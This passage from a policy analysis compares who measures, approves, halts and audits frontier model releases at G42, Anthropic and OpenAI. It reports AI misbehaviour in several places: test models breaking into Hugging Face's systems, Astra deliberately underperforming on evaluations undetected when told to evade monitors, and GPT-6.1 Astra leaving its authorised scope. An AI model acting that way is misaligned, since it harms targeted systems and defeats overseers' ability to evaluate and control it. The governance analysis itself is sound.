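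Anthropic asked internal teams and outside experts to comment on these reports. But the chief executive and the RSO could decide before receiving the comments and use them to improve later assessments. For high-stakes issues, they would "likely" ask for comments before deciding.

If the chief executive and the RSO decided to go ahead, they had to share the decision, the report and the comments with the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body, before the company acted. Neither the directors nor the trust had to approve the release, and Anthropic set no waiting period in which they could object. The directors did have to approve any change to the policy, after consulting the trust, so the chief executive and the RSO could not raise a threshold on their own to let a model through.

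Version 2.2 had no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. Since they made the determination together, and approving deployments was one of the RSO's own duties, it seems the RSO could block a release by refusing to agree. Nobody at G42 clearly has such a veto. But the RSO was also the chief science officer, who normally answers to the chief executive, so using the veto could have meant defying his boss.

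Besides ordering a full assessment, the RSO could act alone to limit further training if a model came out just below a threshold, until ASL-3 protections were in place. At G42, no named person can slow down training when a model is close to a threshold.

If Anthropic could not put ASL-3 protections in place immediately, the chief executive and the RSO could approve interim measures, such as sending questions in a dangerous field to a weaker model. They had to share the plan with the directors and the trust. G42's temporary exceptions serve a similar purpose but can simply suspend a rule, whereas Anthropic's interim measures had to give the same assurance as the standard they replaced. If no interim measure could do so, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model until it could meet the standard.

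Staff could report breaches anonymously to the RSO. Anthropic committed to investigating every report, documenting any corrective action and periodically publishing some information about the reports. The RSO had to update the directors regularly on substantial cases and overall trends, whereas G42's Governance Board reports only the cases it considers material to management.

### The ASL-3 decision of May 2025

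Anthropic first activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. G42's biology threshold is similar.

Under version 2.2, the decision belonged to Kaplan and the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They could apply ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because the company had not shown that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. They did not need to find that it was dangerous, and Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the protections.

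To keep the model at ASL-2, staff would have had to identify the most likely ways someone could use it to cause harm and produce strong evidence from tests that it lacked the necessary skills. They would also have had to show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not get useful help from a version without its safety training, and to forecast whether further training or better prompting would change the results before the next round of tests. A model below the threshold could still fail this assessment, because Anthropic also had to allow for improvements that outsiders might make to it.

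Suppose the testers had thought there was a one-in-five chance that the model could give this kind of help. A company that adds safeguards only after proving a model is dangerous would have released it with baseline protections. Under Anthropic's rule, that chance would almost certainly have been too high to stay at ASL-2. The rule lowers the chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, but it also leads to some unnecessary safeguards, which can get in the way of legitimate researchers. Anthropic anticipated such a case in version 2.2, noting that it might be unable to rule out a risk for a substantial period even though no model was demonstrably close to the threshold.

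Preparation also made the decision easier. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not need ASL-3. The company started work on the protections anyway because it expected coming models to be more likely to need them. Without that head start, Anthropic would probably have had to delay Claude Opus 4 or rely on interim measures, and the two decision-makers would have been under more pressure to find the model safe.

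The episode also shows a weakness in the procedure. Version 2.2, which took effect that same month, made one change, narrowing the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued, reasonably, that the biological threat depends on large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. But under the policy, the chief executive and the RSO propose such changes, so the people who had to judge whether Anthropic met the standard had also proposed relaxing it. The directors had to agree, and outsiders know about the change because Anthropic published it in a log.

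G42 has no rule for inconclusive results, so its staff could have concluded from the same evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, which covered models able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective assessment than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5.

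Anthropic's policy required a similar analysis only for models above the threshold, so the company did more than its finding called for. However, a stricter pair of decision-makers might have applied the rule that covered Claude Opus 4. That rule limits judgement but still leaves a good deal of it to two people.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 two weeks after that announcement. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, appears to be the current version. The RSO now proposes updates, approves relevant development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, oversees implementation, receives reports of non-compliance and interprets the policy. The log of revisions after version 3.0 does not mention the office, so the differences from 2025 presumably date from the February rewrite.

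The RSO no longer has a personal duty to tell the directors about serious breaches. Instead, Anthropic as a company promises to notify them promptly of any substantiated breach with a material safety risk, and to update them every quarter on all reports. The RSO also lost the power to order a full assessment or limit training alone when Anthropic dropped the testing schedule that included those powers. In 2025 the RSO was responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, mainly through the policy, but now has the narrower job of implementing the policy.

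Approval now centres on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's publicly deployed models and some it uses only internally, and must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's experts draft it, and the chief executive and the RSO decide whether the assessment is adequate and approve any resulting deployment or development plans. They then promptly share their decision with the directors and the trust. In 2025 they had to share it before the company went ahead, so the directors and the trust may now learn of some decisions too late to object.

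Risk Reports are not timed to model releases, so if Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between two reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. Anthropic's policy does not specify how this analysis is approved, though the RSO's general duty to approve deployment decisions should cover the release itself.

The directors and the trust have gained power in one situation. Suppose a new Claude model could help someone make a biological weapon, but three competitors already sell equally dangerous models. Anthropic might argue that its own release would add little to the danger, an argument it calls a marginal risk analysis. If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the directors and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the rule as applying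 when a decision rests partly on this argument. In version 3.4, however, a partial role only requires Anthropic to publish more analysis. Anthropic does not specify who judges whether the role is major.

The commitment to pause changed the most. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to restrict deployment and further training if it could not meet the required standard, though it reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It now promises a delay only for models that cross its threshold for automated research, and only if it has a significant lead or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. GovAI calls the threshold a very high bar. A model crosses it if it could replace all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons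 that probably include automation.

Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a model that could help a novice make a known type of biological weapon. It does not promise to delay if those protections prove inadequate, but it may still do so, and in version 3.4 it states that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that its commitments do not cover.

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a company that pauses alone lets the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and loses its own ability to do safety research. Kaplan told Time magazine that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

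G42's written rule is now stricter than Anthropic's because its duty to restrict or pause does not depend on what competitors do, but the rule is of limited use until someone has the authority to apply it. Anthropic's new position is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which rule out deploying a model whose risk stays above a threshold. Anthropic could reply that the commitments let each company set its own thresholds.

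### The five questions

The table compares Anthropic's version 3.4 with what G42 has published.

| Question | Anthropic | G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Who measures the model? | Internal experts, who also draft the Risk Report | Not specified; "independent teams" for frontier models since October 2025 |
| Who makes the threshold determination? | The chief executive and the RSO, by approving the Risk Report | Not specified |
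| Who approves release? | The chief executive and the RSO; the directors and the trust as well if marginal risk plays a major role | The frontier committee approves uses of a model; final sign-off is unclear |
| Who can overrule or halt? | The RSO, probably, by refusing approval; the directors and the trust when their approval is necessary | The RAI Review Committee can stop projects in "extreme cases"; nobody has the stated task of ordering a pause |
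| Who checks afterwards? | A third party, about once a year, on procedure; outside reviewers of Risk Reports in some cases | An outside auditor, once a year, with no published result |

A single officer makes it easier for staff to know whom to tell. A tester at Anthropic who gets an alarming result can take it to the RSO, who must interpret the policy and has a say in whether the model is released. A tester at G42 might have to choose among the board, the frontier committee and the RAI Team. Anthropic also promises to keep the post filled, while at least one of the four offices on G42's board may no longer exist.

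G42's arrangement provides wider expertise, whereas Anthropic's RSO has to get legal and security advice from others. Four people are also harder to pressure than one, provided they all know about a decision.

Anthropic's chief executive must approve every Risk Report, so he cannot later claim that nobody told him about a danger. G42's published rules give its chief executive no such task. One drawback of Anthropic's approach is that the chief executive probably has the strongest commercial reasons to launch. G42's frontier committee could in principle refuse a model without asking G42's chief executive. That would make it more independent than Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, if G42's chief executive does not sit on the committee and cannot overrule it. G42 has not published whether either condition holds.

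The clearest difference is that outsiders can check more of what Anthropic does. Anthropic has published its findings on named models, its reasons for acting on Claude Opus 4 before it was certain, and the changes it makes to its rules. It has also admitted breaking those rules. In October 2024, it reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. Outsiders could not verify that judgment, but they can see which rules the company broke and how it changed them afterwards. G42's main safety documents contain nothing comparable.

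### An officer from inside the company

Anthropic's RSO is as much an insider as the members of G42's board. Kaplan helped found the company, presumably owns a significant share of it and, as Chief Science Officer, probably plays a large part in developing the models he has to judge. Andrew Jackson was in much the same position in early 2025, when he led G42's board and ran Inception. If G42 was wrong to allow this, it is hard to see why it would be acceptable at Anthropic, whose models are much closer to the dangerous capabilities in question.

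The 2026 rewrite strengthens the objection, because the officer responsible for the policy publicly defended weakening it. Mowshowitz argues that version 3 rests on trust, since Anthropic can change it at any time and, in his view, very little in it would bind the company to act against its own judgement. In a companion post, he writes that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, though he credits it with announcing this openly in advance. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who supported the changes, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers public goals. Even if Karnofsky is right, public goals leave more to the judgement of the RSO and the chief executive.

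Anthropic's policy answers the objection only indirectly, by giving people other than the RSO ways to find out about a bad decision and challenge it. Staff can now choose who receives a report of non-compliance, and the options must include an executive who does not report to the RSO. Any report about the RSO's conduct goes to at least one director. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Reports, so they can notice if the public version leaves out something important.

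These checks have limits. The employees also work for Anthropic, and the annual third-party review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right. A Risk Report must have an outside review only if it covers a model above the automated research threshold and its public version omits important information, or if the trust requests one.

The trust's power to request a review is the best answer to the objection, because it does not depend on the RSO or the chief executive. Anthropic added it in April 2026, along with the power to approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly, so the trust should know when a review is worth requesting. The trust still cannot ordinarily stop a release. G42's published rules do not give any outside director even the power to request a review.

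## How OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group compares

OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, lets its directors reverse a decision to release a model, a power that does not appear in G42's or Anthropic's published rules. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), advises on it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its equivalent of G42's framework, sets out this arrangement. Version 2, dated April 2025, still seems to be the current text, although OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise it.

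### What the group reviews

The framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning that a model speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase existing risks, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold would create an unprecedented kind of threat, so OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it. The harms in question are thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

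The SAG approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how someone could use a model to cause such harm. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. On 29 September 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the system card, a public safety report, for its GPT-6 Astra model. The appendix covers "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. The SAG would settle any staff disagreement about whether a product like this needed a new review. G42 has not said who settles the similar question of whether a model counts as frontier.

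Every covered model goes through automated tests before release, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The SAG receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an assessment by outside experts. The scores alone do not settle the finding, because the group also considers how reliable the tests were. At OpenAI, people have to draw a conclusion even about a model with low scores, whereas G42's benchmark presumption can clear a model without anyone doing so.

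If a model is over a threshold, the SAG also receives a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work, and the remaining risk. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which makes the group more likely to propose conditions on a launch than to oppose it outright.

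In the hypothetical case above, testers extracted weapons advice from a G42 model in 3% of attempts. If OpenAI's SAG reviewed such a model, it might find that rate too high for general sale and recommend releasing the model only to vetted hospitals and universities. Nobody at G42 clearly has the job of making that finding. OpenAI's chief executive could still reject the SAG's recommendation and put the model on general sale.

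### Who has the last word

OpenAI gives "all final decisions" to its leadership, which it defines as the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates. These include whether to release a model and whether to accept the residual risk. Leadership can also act without the SAG. OpenAI says in the framework that the group does not have the ability to "filibuster", so it cannot delay a launch by withholding its advice. Read literally, this would let OpenAI release a model before the SAG had finished its review. OpenAI's promise not to release a High model without adequate safeguards would still apply, but leadership would judge whether the company had kept it.

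Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the SAG's formal position can differ from what most of its members think. If five of seven members thought the safeguards inadequate but the chair agreed with the other two, the SAG could recommend releasing the model, and leadership would have no objection to override. OpenAI's framework does not name the SAG's members, whereas G42 named the four members of its board in February 2025.

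The directors' Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports, but the power to reverse a decision belongs to the full board of directors. The framework does not require leadership to notify the committee before a release or after rejecting the SAG's advice. This is a step back from the framework's first version, quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, under which the SAG was to send its reports to leadership and the directors at the same time.

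*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* therefore seems generous in giving OpenAI 90% for oversight by a committee of directors. Directors who learn of a release after it happens can withdraw a model that runs on OpenAI's servers, but they cannot recall one whose weights the company has published.

OpenAI employees may have a better chance of finding out about an override. They can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive, and could compare it with the launch announcement to see whether leadership had overruled the SAG. G42 has not published a similar right for its employees.

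Leadership also makes the final decision on changes to the framework, after a recommendation from the SAG. Anthropic's 2025 policy required its directors to approve such changes, and G42 requires approval from its Executive Leadership Committee.

### The May 2026 framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, exists mainly to meet legal requirements. It serves as the company's safety framework under California's Senate Bill 53 and as the public summary of the one it maintains under the European Union's Code of Practice. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for legal compliance in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in the EU. The Irish company's directors oversee large-scale risks for EU purposes. For details of who decides on deployment, OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, so the chief executive or a delegate still makes the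 final decision.

The new document adds two useful promises. OpenAI will not release a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it will record why it considers a risk acceptable, drawing on the SAG's recommendations. Breaking the first promise could lead to a fine in California. But OpenAI's leadership decides what is acceptable, so evidence that the SAG disagreed would probably not prove a violation by itself.

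OpenAI also writes that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. When OpenAI makes a material change to the new framework, it must present the change to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish directors, and publish its reasons within 30 days. The directors have an oversight role at that point, and the text does not mention their approval.

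### Disputes over what the framework requires

Critics have already accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), safety experts claimed that the company had not put in place the required safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model takes harmful actions nobody asked for. OpenAI replied that the requirement applies only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work on its own for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this.

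The text supports both readings. The framework's safeguards for a High cyber model include protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use, without conditions. The reference to autonomy is in the neighbouring description of the risk, which explains why the protection matters. The SAG oversees compliance with the framework, so it presumably had a view, but OpenAI does not give it or anyone else the general task of interpreting the rules. Anthropic gives that task to its Responsible Scaling Officer.

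The question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both running with safeguards weakened so that they were less likely than usual to refuse cyber requests. Fortune noted that the models had reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to meet the autonomy condition.

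OpenAI said it would take its findings to the SAG and the Safety and Security Committee once it had finished investigating, so the SAG's review would come after the harm. Under version 2, the group had no clear duty to review such a test beforehand, because most of its work starts when OpenAI plans to deploy a model. OpenAI can bring a model under the framework during development, but only if it forecasts a severe risk.

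### Naming GPT-6 Astra Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had already paused some research after the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

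The same post contains a clear rule about who can stop work. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity", and they do not need to reach an executive first. G42 has not published an equivalent rule for either training runs or models in use. OpenAI's rule covers individual incidents and gives these teams no say over whether the company should release a model.

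On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. OpenAI also concluded in the post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It introduced both findings with "we believe" or "we now believe" and did not mention the SAG, Altman or the directors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release two days later, also does not identify who made the decision.

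The framework suggests that the SAG should have determined that Astra was Critical, assessed the safeguards and made a recommendation, and that Altman or his delegate should have accepted the residual risk. This is an inference from the rules, which the two announcements do not confirm. The chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, and a vice-president of research, Amelia Glaese, spoke to reporters about the August safety requirements, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. They may have shaped the requirements, but their comments do not show that either approved the release.

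Whoever accepted the residual risk had a difficult judgement to make. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past Astra's own refusals, though OpenAI also has further filters and limits access to the most advanced cyber functions. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

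But Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. A cautious decision-maker could have delayed the release for that reason, while another could have pointed out that Astra behaved better than the model already on sale.

The timing also raises the question of whether OpenAI followed its framework, which requires it to halt further development of a Critical cyber model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped much of its work on Astra in August but continued some training under stricter controls. It restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

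OpenAI can reasonably argue that its August requirements were the standard the framework called for. But it wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, and it apparently did not. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). So staff had to judge whether the new controls were sufficient even though the company's main safety document did not define "sufficient" for a Critical model. OpenAI has not identified who made that judgement.

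G42 could face the same problem, because it has promised to add a higher threshold only after a model reaches an existing one. Staff would then be writing the stricter rules while that model was waiting for release.

It is also uncertain who now prepares the SAG's evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). If the report is right, the SAG may depend more on teams that also build the products.

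### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than a month after the Astra release, OpenAI decided against releasing its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report in September 2026, wrote that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company was holding the model back and cited it as an example of a model that needed more time to meet its safety standards.

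Neither account identifies who made the decision. The SAG may have found the safeguards against misalignment inadequate, and leadership may have agreed. Leadership may instead have acted on the test results without waiting for the group, as the framework allows. Or the staff responsible for the model may have concluded that it was not ready and never asked for approval. The outcome was cautious in every case, but only the first would show that the SAG had any influence.

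The process in the November post starts earlier than the one in version 2. A model must now pass one safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. This is weaker than version 2, which sends every covered deployment to the SAG. The wording may be looser because it covers more decisions, many of them about research that the SAG did not previously have to examine. If it also applies to public releases, the SAG's role has shrunk.

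OpenAI has yet to settle this in a revised framework. In September, it proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* to require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. The SAG would be an obvious body to approve that documentation. Doing so would give it a regular role in training decisions, which it lacks under version 2.

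### Should leadership be able to override the group?

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called for an end to leadership's power to override the SAG. The argument is that the chief executive is under more commercial pressure than anyone else at the company, and that a safety review is worth little if the person under that pressure can ignore it. The public might not learn of an override, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployment decisions but not whether the SAG agreed with them. Readers of the Astra announcements cannot tell whether the group supported the release, opposed it or split.

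OpenAI's recent conduct has made the objection more persuasive. In November 2026 California sued the company, and Attorney General Rob Bonta accused it of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested these allegations, and they do not establish that leadership overruled the SAG in any of the 80 cases.

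There are good reasons to leave the decision with an executive. A chief executive who must personally accept a risk cannot blame a committee when something goes wrong, and the directors can dismiss him. The SAG's members are not accountable in the same way. Leadership's power to override the SAG can also make the company safer, because leadership can stop a model that the SAG has cleared. If the SAG could delay every decision, it could also delay an urgent restriction.

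A veto might also be weaker than it looks, because leadership appoints the members every year and a chief executive who resented a refusal could choose more agreeable people next time. Members who only advise may speak more frankly, because their objection alone does not cancel a launch.

The case for an accountable executive depends on people being able to find out which executive decided. OpenAI lets the chief executive delegate the decision, and its announcements about Astra don't identify which of them made it. If an approved model later caused serious harm, the directors could presumably establish who had accepted the risk, but customers and the public could not. OpenAI could fix this with very little effort by publishing the decision-maker's name with each system card.

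The arguments about speed and caution justify letting an executive stop or restrict a model without the SAG's agreement, but they do little to justify letting an executive release one against the group's advice, since a launch can nearly always wait a few days. OpenAI could require its directors' consent for such a release and disclose that leadership had asked for it. Anthropic already requires approval from its directors and its trust when a release depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous.

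This would have drawbacks. The directors would need to judge technical evidence quickly, with help from the staff who had produced it. Leadership might also press the chair to avoid a formal objection, so the rule would work only if the directors could see how each SAG member had voted. Even so, a chief executive who wanted to launch a model over the SAG's objection would have to persuade the directors.

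Outside evaluators may supply some of the missing scrutiny. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will get access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo, for instance, will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The evaluators may reveal that a release was unwise, but they have no stated power to prevent one.

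### The three companies side by side

In the table, "stated" means a company's published text assigns the task, "implied" means the answer follows from its other rules, and "not found" means its main published documents contain no answer.

| Question | G42 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures the model? | **Stated**, without names: "independent teams" for frontier models | **Stated**: internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | **Implied**: the Preparedness team or its successors; outside evaluators in some cases |
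| Who makes the threshold determination? | **Not found** | **Implied**: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, by approving the Risk Report | **Stated**: the SAG, subject to leadership's final decision |
| Who approves release? | **Stated** for uses of a model: the frontier committee. **Not found** for the model as a whole | **Stated**: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the directors and the trust | **Stated**: the chief executive or a delegate |
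| Who can overrule or halt? | **Stated** for "extreme cases": the RAI Review Committee. **Not found** for a pause in training | **Implied**: the Responsible Scaling Officer, by refusing approval. **Stated** in some cases: the directors and the trust | **Stated**: leadership can override the SAG, the directors can reverse leadership, and staff can pause flagged activity |
| Who checks afterwards? | **Stated**: an external auditor every year. **Not found**: any result | **Stated**: a third party, about once a year, on procedure | **Stated**: the Safety and Security Committee, and internal legal and compliance reviews. **Not found**: an outside audit of release decisions |

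G42's frontier committee has more formal power than the SAG because it can approve uses of AI, while the SAG can only make recommendations. But the SAG's place in the process is much clearer. OpenAI staff know which report to send it, when to send it and who acts on its recommendation, whereas G42's committees and RAI Team have overlapping claims to the final sign-off. If some models never reach G42's committee while the SAG sees all of OpenAI's, the SAG may prevent more harm despite having less power.

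G42 is also stricter than OpenAI in one respect, because its duty to restrict or pause has no exception for what competitors release. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

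The SAG's first task is the most useful one for G42 to copy. G42 could have its independent teams send the frontier committee a short report on every new model, and require the committee to record whether the model has crossed a threshold. This would fill the gap in the second row of the table without changing who approves a release, and it would give G42's external auditor a decision to check.
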